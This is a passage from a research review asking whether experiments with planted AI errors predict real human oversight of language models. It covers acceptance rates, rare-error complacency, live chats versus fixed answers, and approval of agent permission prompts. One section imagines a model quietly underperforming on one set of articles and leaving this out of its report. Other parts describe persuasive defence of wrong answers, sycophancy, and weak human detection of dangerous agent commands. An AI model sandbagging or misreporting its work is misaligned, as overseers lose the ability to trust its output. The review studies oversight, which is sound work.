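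It is less clear whether a real model would have held out like this. Liu and colleagues defend the design by citing research in which leading models often stick to a wrong first answer, but they also cite evidence that models sometimes back down when challenged, even from a right one. People catch some natural errors because the model backs down, so a model that never does would make oversight look worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planted misinformation doesn't fully capture natural hallucinations, and they did not compare the two.

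Their measure, however, can understate how often participants accept the errors they see. It divides the number of false statements in a participant's finished work by the number planted, but GPT-4 supplied the false travel details only when the conversation reached the relevant topic. Someone who came across eight of the 20 and kept six would have accepted 75% of the errors they saw, but would score 30%. GPT-4 may also have made errors that weren't planted, which the measure leaves out.

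In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had participants answer logic and reasoning questions with ChatGPT open in a window beside them, which they could consult if they chose. The researchers controlled whether its answers were right. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that people consulted it more than half the time, and that those who did adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy regardless of time pressure or incentives. People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on fluid intelligence and enjoyment of thinking, followed it more readily.

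That 80% is well above the 64% in the meal study and the rates in Wen and colleagues' table. The source of the errors may not explain the gap, because the tasks and participants differ too. People who chose to consult ChatGPT were also probably the least sure of the answer, whereas participants in the other two studies saw the AI's output whether they wanted it or not.

When people encounter a wrong answer in real life, they are often trying to get something else done, as in the Copenhagen task, rather than looking for errors. Blanchard and colleagues focus on chatbots that speak for an organisation, where users may also assume that someone has checked the answers. In one Canadian case they cite, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. Blanchard and colleagues found little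 direct evidence on how people treat such chatbots, and most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it.

### Learning where a model fails

An editor who works with the same chatbot for months may learn that it is good at biographies and bad at canals. If errors cluster by topic, this knowledge helps the editor choose which answers to check. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 40 of those errors are in the 100 answers about canals, an editor could find 80% of the errors by checking only 10% of the answers. If a researcher had scattered the same 50 errors at random, checking the canal answers would find about five of them, or 10%, and experience with the chatbot would not help the editor choose better ones to check.

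Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group of questions is worth warning people about:

Coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

The canal answers have a coverage of 80% and an error ratio of 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. If errors were spread randomly across topics, every topic would have an error ratio of about 50 ÷ 950 = 0.05.

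Real models' errors do cluster. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then looked for skills where a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. This could mean that better models' errors have less of a pattern for people to learn, but a more accurate model would also tend to have fewer skills above a fixed cut-off even if its errors were just as concentrated.

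The researchers then tested whether people can use such patterns. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and went through the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail (d = 0.88). The study had no untaught control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice.

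The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit, though it rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that similar teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly when they used a language model. Stringham and colleagues point out that people can know an AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. That knowledge can still be enough for oversight, since an editor who distrusts a date can look it up or cut it.

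Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tends to fail improved error detection on three kinds of task. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weaker and more mixed effects across the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review. But none of those studies varied the subject matter to see whether people check more carefully in areas they know to be risky. An experiment with randomly placed errors couldn't show the benefit of a specific warning, because the errors would have no pattern to warn people about.

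However, people may not pick up on every pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 577 US adults to watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The researchers chose how many diagrams came out wrong and whether the failures were on the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because an AI that fails at easy things and succeeds at hard ones is behaving unlike a person.

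Participants bid an average of 23 cents after the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents after it failed on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. If this result holds, planting errors in odd places only slightly distorts estimates of how willing people are to use an AI. But the data are also compatible with a gap of about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of watching the tool fail two more times. And since participants learned whether each diagram was right, the study did not test whether they would have spotted the failures themselves.

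### Quietly worse work

In all the studies above, an error is something on the screen, such as a false date or a broken line of code. A model could also do less than it is able to. In an invented example, a publisher asks a model to find the wrong dates in two sets of equally difficult articles, one about canals and one about railways. The model finds 60% of them in the canal articles but only 50% in the railway articles, because it stops searching the railway articles sooner, and it leaves this out of its report.

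The model's report on one article gives an editor little evidence of the pattern, because the model misses many dates in both sets. The pattern appears only across many articles, and only if someone thinks to compare the two sets. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with the usual 80% probability takes roughly 390 wrong dates in each set.

This kind of failure is hard to script. A researcher could plant an incomplete list of wrong dates, but participants could not know that the model was able to find the rest, and the list would contain no false statement that the usual measures could count as caught or missed. Experiments with planted errors therefore leave out a failure that people reviewing one output at a time would rarely notice. If real models fail this way, these experiments make oversight look better than it is.

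### Which way planted errors bias the results

It is unknown whether planted errors are generally easier or harder to catch than the errors language models make. McAleese and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their result suggests that planted errors are harder to catch, but all the natural bugs in their study had already been caught once. None of the other studies tested the same people on both planted errors and a fair sample of natural errors from the same model.

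For a particular experiment, it is easier to guess whether planted errors make people look better or worse at catching errors than they are. A hand-edited date that clashes with the next sentence probably makes them look better, and so does a flaw that repeats from one question to the next. Bugs that contractors have tested against a critic probably make people look worse, at least compared with how they would do on a model's ordinary errors. Random placement matters little for newcomers, who haven't had time to learn a pattern, but it could make someone who has used the same model for a year look much worse than they are. A reader who wants to apply a catch rate to real oversight needs to know how the researchers made the errors, as well as how many they planted.

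A fair test would start with a large batch of ordinary outputs from one model. Experts with no time limit would find the natural errors, including those a hurried reader would miss. Researchers would then plant similar kinds of errors in some of the correct outputs, and the same participants would check both the outputs with natural errors and those with planted ones. Part of this is feasible, since Wen and colleagues used tasks that came with either answers that several untimed readers had agreed on or an average of 34 tests per program. Finding enough natural errors would take a lot of work. If a model errs once in 100 answers, the experts would have to verify about 10,000 answers to collect 100 errors.

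## Whether people check less when errors are rare

Researchers can script an AI to make frequent errors so that they don't have to collect rare natural ones, but frequent errors may also change how people check. An editor who finds a wrong date in every fourth answer has good reason to keep looking dates up, but may stop if only one answer in a hundred has a wrong date.

### How often scripted and real AI is wrong

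A simulated AI is often wrong about a quarter of the time, as in the meal study, and its error rate can be higher than its stated accuracy suggests. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to choose, within 20 seconds, which of four coffee machines in a building would serve them soonest. They describe their simulated AI as 75% accurate, but this is an average score that gives half a point for a mediocre suggestion. The AI suggested the best machine in only five of every eight trials. The study counts accepting any other suggestion as over-reliance, so by that standard the AI was wrong 37.5% of the time. Participants were not told how accurate it was and got no feedback in the main trials, so they had to guess how wary to be.

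The advice was wrong even more often in the experiment that Collins criticises for misleading its participants. Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with advice from a statistical model described as 85% accurate. The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions, which reduced the number of correct predictions in the 36 test cases from 29 (81%) to 21 (58.3%). They stopped at eight because participants might lose trust in an AI that made many obvious mistakes, so they evidently expected error frequency to affect behaviour.

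Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the model about 10% of the time under either time limit. The model was wrong on seven of those cases, so participants can't have rejected more than about 40% of its natural errors, even if all their disagreements were on those seven. The 48% and 67% figures are for errors that the researchers chose because participants should have known enough to spot them.

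Error rates for real chatbots vary by task and model. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. An editor checking the voting logistics answers only for harmful mistakes would therefore find them less than half as often as one checking for every wrong detail.

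ChatGPT's answers to the voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in ten, Copilot's one in four and Claude's one in three. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Nix (2026) describes in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* an earlier study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated, but that figure isn't comparable because an incomplete answer may contain no mistakes.

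On some tasks, real chatbots err about as often as scripted ones. An experiment with a 25% error rate would be realistic for Copilot on voting logistics, but not for a chatbot that gets one out of every 20 or 100 answers wrong.

### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence that rarity matters comes from visual search. People looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, varied how many images contained a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

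*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion c shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) did not change reliably (difference 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

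The true shift may be smaller than this average. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. The analysis also compares rare targets with targets that appear about half the time, and the shift was larger when the gap between the two frequencies was larger. Moving from a scripted AI that errs in 25% of its answers to an accurate model should therefore have less effect than moving from 50% to 1%.

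Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the later session was also a test with no patients waiting. But patients' health depended on the normal work, so higher stakes did not prevent the misses.

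People may also miss a rare kind of error even when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted the common items (those that appeared more than 1% of the time) in 92% of cases, but the rarest (less than 0.15% of the time) in only 27%. An editor who often corrects a chatbot's dates could likewise overlook its first invented quotation. This comparison is less well controlled than the mammogram study because the rare and common items were different objects.

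Not every study finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. Participants made few errors, so the task may have been too easy to show an effect. If so, rarity might matter little when a model's mistakes are absurd and more when they are plausible.

### Steady automation and the first failure

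In research on automation, complacency means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested for complacency in 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. Participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel while an automated system watched four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block, and participants had to catch the malfunctions the system missed.

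For some participants, the system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with a constant system caught far fewer, and their detection rate did not differ significantly between the system that missed two malfunctions per block and the one that missed seven.

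This result complicates the argument from visual search, because the automation's error rate apparently made no difference, while whether that rate stayed constant did. But each constant condition had few participants, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference between them. Even the better system missed one malfunction in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence about automation that fails once in a hundred times.

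*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a further experiment in which participants had only to watch the gauges. They caught the system's failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Most crowd workers in AI experiments also judge one item at a time with no other task. They may stay alert in conditions where an editor with a deadline and other work would not.

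A failure can restore some of the lost attention. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had used a constant system then caught more malfunctions than before, but fewer than those who had used the alternating one. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also became less willing to bet on a model after seeing it make mistakes, though the researchers had pointed the mistakes out.

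In a short scripted experiment, nearly everyone encounters an error early on. If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, only about 0.3% of people who read 20 answers will encounter no errors. If the chance is 2%, about 67% will encounter none. A study with frequent errors therefore mostly measures how people check after the AI has failed, whereas many people who oversee an accurate model have not yet seen it fail.

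### One thousand answers

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 answers from a scripted AI that is wrong 40% of the time and 1,000 from a model that is wrong 2% of the time. In the invented figures below, the editor flags answers less readily when errors are rare. The last column shows the results if the editor kept the original threshold for flagging.

| | 40% wrong | 2% wrong, higher threshold | 2% wrong, same threshold |
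|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged (H) | 320 (80%) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Wrong answers missed | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct answers flagged (F) | 120 (20%) | 49 (5%) | 196 (20%) |
| Flags that are right | 73% | 17% | 8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.68 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

The editor is almost equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones in both cases. But a researcher relying on the scripted experiment would expect the editor to miss four of the accurate model's 20 errors, when the editor would actually miss ten. Even so, the editor misses far fewer errors than with the scripted AI, because the accurate model makes so few. Whether a study of frequent errors exaggerates the safety of oversight therefore depends on whether safety is measured by the share of errors caught or the number missed.

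Raising the threshold can be reasonable. It lets six more errors through but spares the editor 147 needless flags, so it is the better choice unless a missed error is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless flag. A wrong canal date might not be that bad, but a wrong drug dose almost certainly would be.

### What is missing for language models

A limited search found no experiment that varied how often a language model was wrong and measured what share of its errors people caught. Anthis and colleagues varied how often an AI drawing tool failed, but did not test whether people spotted the failures.

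Rarity could matter more when checking text than in visual search, because an editor can accept a date without looking it up, while people searching images at least look at each one. An editor who looks up one date in ten will catch about one wrong date in ten, however good the reference book. Looking dates up also becomes less rewarding as the model improves. An editor finds a mistake about once every four look-ups at a 25% error rate, and about once every hundred at 1%. If editors then look up fewer dates, they have less information for telling wrong dates from correct ones, so rare errors could reduce d′ as well as raise c.

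A direct test would be feasible if the effect is large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in H from 80% to 50%, a study needs about 40 wrong answers in each condition. At a 2% error rate, 40 people who read 50 answers each would see about 40 wrong answers in total. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would require about 290 such people for the low-error condition alone.

### Suspicion, feedback and stakes

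People may check more in scripted experiments because frequent errors make them suspicious, rather than because rare errors make other people complacent. Either way, the scripted study will overstate H for an accurate model. But suspicion would also raise F, so participants could seem vigilant while rejecting many good answers.

A more serious objection is that the low-prevalence effect depends partly on feedback, which people who oversee language models rarely get. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies of road hazards, cancerous blood cells and face matching in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

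Without feedback, rarity can even broaden what people count as an error. In some sorting tasks, people began to count borderline cases once clear ones became scarce. An editor who seldom sees a wrong date might similarly start flagging dates that are merely imprecise. But an editor who looks up every date does get feedback, and if the model is accurate, nearly every date turns out to be right. Experience could therefore give the most conscientious editors the most reason to check less.

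Truthful feedback after each answer thus does little to counter the effect of rarity. Misleading feedback works better, because it makes people think that targets are more common or that they have missed more of them. But in one mammogram task, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for finding rare targets also help, but that frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two favoured different targets.

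*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. A publisher could do something similar by mixing known errors into a chatbot's answers and telling editors afterwards which ones they had missed. The editors' work would then be more like a planted-error experiment, and catch rates from such experiments might better predict how many errors the editors catch.

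## Whether reading a fixed answer resembles working with a live model

Most of the experiments described so far show people a fixed answer. A live model adds at least five things, some of which make errors easier to catch and others harder.

A person working with a live model chooses the question, which probably makes errors harder to catch. An editor who asks when "the canal" opened, without naming it, may get the correct date for a different canal. But the editor knows what the date is for, and a crowd worker judging an answer to someone else's question may not.

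The user can also ask again, which should help expose some mistakes. If the date is 1859 in the first answer and 1869 in the second, at least one is wrong. Asking again won't expose a mistake that appears in every answer.

A live model can tailor its defence to the user's doubt, as GPT-4 did when it talked some of Liu and colleagues' participants out of their objections. That makes errors harder to catch. However, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models also tend to agree with users too readily, which is known as sycophancy. This helps an editor who rightly objects to 1859, but gives an editor who already believes 1859 is correct even less reason to check.

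Experience with a chatbot could help an editor by teaching them where it fails, or hinder them by weakening their habit of checking. Short experiments capture little of either effect. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, average 20 hours a week with it. Many online experiments, by contrast, last about ten minutes.

Finally, a user can hand a live model a whole task. For example, an editor might tell an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) to correct the dates in 200 articles. The editor then sees the results, or a stream of permission requests, instead of one answer at a time, which almost certainly makes individual errors harder to catch.

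### Fixed advice from GPT-4o

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of discouraging people from accepting a model's mistakes. They used GPT-4o to prepare right and wrong advice on two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The 400 participants answered each question, saw advice that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw plain advice. Others saw advice with a disclaimer, advice with highlights on the words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or an argument that supported an option without stating it.

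The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The values in the last two columns come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the published rates.

| Advice | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Correct advice rejected (F) | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance to reject (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
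| Unsure words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Option not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting led people to reject 18 percentage points more of the wrong advice but also 14 points more of the correct advice, so it mostly made them suspicious of the advice in general. The disclaimer, a real counterpart to the invented warning about canal dates, cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44%, with no sign that people rejected more of the correct advice. But the evidence is thin. Each condition produced at most about 100 cases of wrong advice, and the disclaimer did not reliably improve people's judgement in a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

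The disclaimer told people to verify the information, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, and they couldn't ask questions about the saved advice, so they could only think harder or trust it less. Editors with a live chatbot could follow the instruction, so the disclaimer might affect them more. But they would also see it every day and could stop noticing it, which might make the effect smaller. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on a model's wrong guidance, which gives some support for the direction of the effect.

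Bo and colleagues had people answer before seeing the advice, to imitate someone already working on a problem, such as a student who tries a question and then checks with ChatGPT. They argue that crowd workers have little stake in the task, so showing them the advice immediately can produce artificially high overreliance. This fits the meal study, where asking people for their own answer first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance. Answering first can therefore change how much people rely on the advice, and Bo and colleagues expect many real users to skip that step. A researcher also has to choose one order for everyone in a group, though an editor using a live chatbot may think first about a familiar canal and ask straight away about an obscure one.

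When answers are scripted, users also don't describe the problem in their own words. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses. A synthetic voice then read a recommendation the researchers had written. Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of the 324 cases (45.7%) where the recommendation contradicted their choice, and in four of the 324 where it matched.

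Röthlingshöfer and colleagues name the scripted answers as a limitation, because real symptom checkers respond to what the user enters. The recommendations also drew on the same description of symptoms that the participant had read, whereas a real chatbot has only the information the user gives it. Their 45.7% figure measures influence rather than overreliance, since the study did not count any diagnosis as correct.

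### When the user supplies the facts

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the best-known test of what happens when the user supplies the facts. In their randomised trial, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios that doctors had written, then said what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were strong models at the time of the trial in late 2024. A control group could use any other method, and usually chose a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

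The figures below come from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | Over 56% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| Control group | Over 40% | No worse than people using a model |

Fixed answers would have hidden most of the gap between the first two rows. If the researchers had saved the models' replies to the full scenarios and shown them to participants, someone who accepted every reply would have scored about 95%, because about that share of the replies would have named the right condition. The participants who used a live model got worse replies because they wrote the prompts themselves and often did not know which details the model needed.

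Science News describes two participants working on the same case, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to seek help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could kill the patient.

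A person who doesn't know that a sudden onset matters will leave it out of the question and see nothing wrong with an answer that ignores it, so the same gap in knowledge helps cause the error and hides it. An experiment with fixed answers can't reproduce this, because the user plays no part in producing the mistake. Scripted studies therefore probably overestimate how well people catch this kind of error.

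The 60-point gap includes failures other than overreliance. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the models also often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Those are failures to judge the reply, while an incomplete question makes the reply worse before anyone judges it. The trial used live models, but the patients were invented. People with their own symptoms know details that no scenario contains, and have more reason to look for a second opinion.

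Doctors normally fill in missing details by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which a doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Follow-up questions from a model, such as "did it start suddenly?", might close much of the gap even if neither the model's medical knowledge nor the user's ability to catch errors improved.

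### The same questions with and without a conversation

The Oxford trial used only ten scenarios. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made a similar comparison with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller, weaker Llama 3.1 8B alone, 50 times per question, and then recruited 650 people for the main study. Participants answered some questions by themselves and others after chatting with one of the models, and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. The researchers required at least one message but did not otherwise tell people how to use the chatbot.

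A model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict the accuracy of people using it. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' accuracy on a subject differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. On individual questions, the correlation between the models' free-answer accuracy and the accuracy of people using them was only about 0.45. If the two accuracies had been the same, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with random variation.

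The gap between models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when people had to answer first. A researcher who showed people saved answers from both models could therefore overestimate how much the better model would help them.

Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o always answered the question correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message did not simply repeat the question. Many people instead asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by omitting a number that the problem needed.

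With saved answers to the full questions, all of these people would have seen a correct answer and could have failed only by rejecting it, which accounts for the 36%. The usual measures of reliance also work poorly for the 43%, because a person can't accept or override an answer that the model never clearly gave.

Conversation could also repair mistakes. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone but that the person using it got right. In 49% of these cases for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, the model gave the person the correct answer, presumably because the person asked in a more helpful way. In about 10%, the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to a correct one during the conversation. In the rest, the person chose the right option without getting it from the model, perhaps by spotting an error or by guessing.

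These percentages show that asking again sometimes works, but not what share of the models' errors people caught, because they cover only conversations that ended well. Overall, chatting with a model helped more than it hurt. When people answered first, chatting then led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. That balance depends on how often these two models were right, and could be quite different for questions that a model usually gets wrong.

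None of these experiments separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of the errors it produces. Researchers could do so by pairing participants, so that one questions a live model, the other reads the transcript, and both judge the same answer. Both would see the same errors, so a difference in how many they caught would come from conversing instead of reading.

### Replacing the person with a second model

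Live studies are expensive, so some researchers use a language model to play the user. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4o to act like a participant, gave it a question and let it chat with each model. They then correlated its accuracy with real people's on questions it had not seen in training. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of results ranked the questions in the same order.

| Method of prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
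|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone did. It made too few of the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on real conversations helped, but for Llama the trained version predicted only slightly better than testing the model alone. These conversations were all about the same kind of multiple-choice question, so the training may not help with other tasks.

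*SIM-UT* (2026), which uses simulated patients to test medical chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. Its simulated patients were based on real conversations, but real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the paper recommends continued monitoring after release. A simulated user can show that a chatbot fails when someone omits a symptom, but provides much weaker evidence about whether a frightened person would notice the failure.

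### Newer models

The models in the Oxford trial and *ChatBench* are several generations old, and newer research mostly leaves out the person who checks the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on how urgently patients needed care. It compared exam-style prompts, which made the model choose one of four letters and banned clarifying questions, with prompts more like those a patient would write. The format affected how often the models appeared to fail. But the researchers wrote the patients' messages, and no patient read the replies.

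*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) instead examined real conversations in four countries of the Global South. The share it classed as high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, so better models can't be assumed to make real conversations safer. The rise may have occurred because people bring more serious problems to a chatbot they consider more capable, rather than because newer models give worse advice to the same question. Conversation records also don't show whether users believed or followed the advice.

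A 2026 model may ask better questions than GPT-4o did, and so make fewer errors from missing facts. It may also defend its remaining errors more skilfully. The gap found in the Oxford trial is therefore a poor estimate of the gap with current models, though its cause should persist wherever a model answers without finding out what the user left out.

### Approving what an agent does

People often supervise agents by answering permission prompts. For example, Claude Code can show the user a command and ask for approval before running it. Companies can count the responses, so these records are the largest body of evidence on oversight in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

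It is tempting to read this as proof that people don't check. But if nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are bad. With H and F now the shares of bad and good actions that people reject:

Approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

The approval rate is known, but p, H and F are not. The table shows three ways people could approve 970 of 1,000 actions.

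| Bad actions | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Detection rate (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

An approval rate limits the detection rate only when bad actions outnumber rejections. If people rejected 30 actions and 100 were bad, they caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 10 were bad, they could have caught any number of them, from none to all.

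In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a scripted assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

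Their overall approval rate was therefore about 73%. If only 1% of the actions had gone too far and people had judged them the same way, the approval rate would have been about 94%, and the detection rate would still have been 59.6%. In practice the detection rate might well fall, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Anthropic also measured detection directly. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, which is a true detection rate because each tester saw exactly one. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

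The detection rate in Yan's study was more than four times as high. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that the premises cover. Yan's participants only judged actions, which were described on screen in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far. Anthropic's testers had code to write and saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Their task was closer to a programmer's normal work, but they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the figure to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic therefore has an interest in human review looking poor, but the gap is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain.

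Other records from Claude Code show people moving away from individual prompts:

- Half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) have created a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic.
- New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic analysis. Blockchain News gives a figure of over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them.
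- Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to the same account by Blockchain News.

The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in instead of approving each step. However, neither an interruption nor a rejection proves that the user caught an error. The user may have changed their mind, and interruptions may rise because experienced users give the agent harder tasks in which more goes wrong. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny, but a user can reject a sound plan because they want something else.

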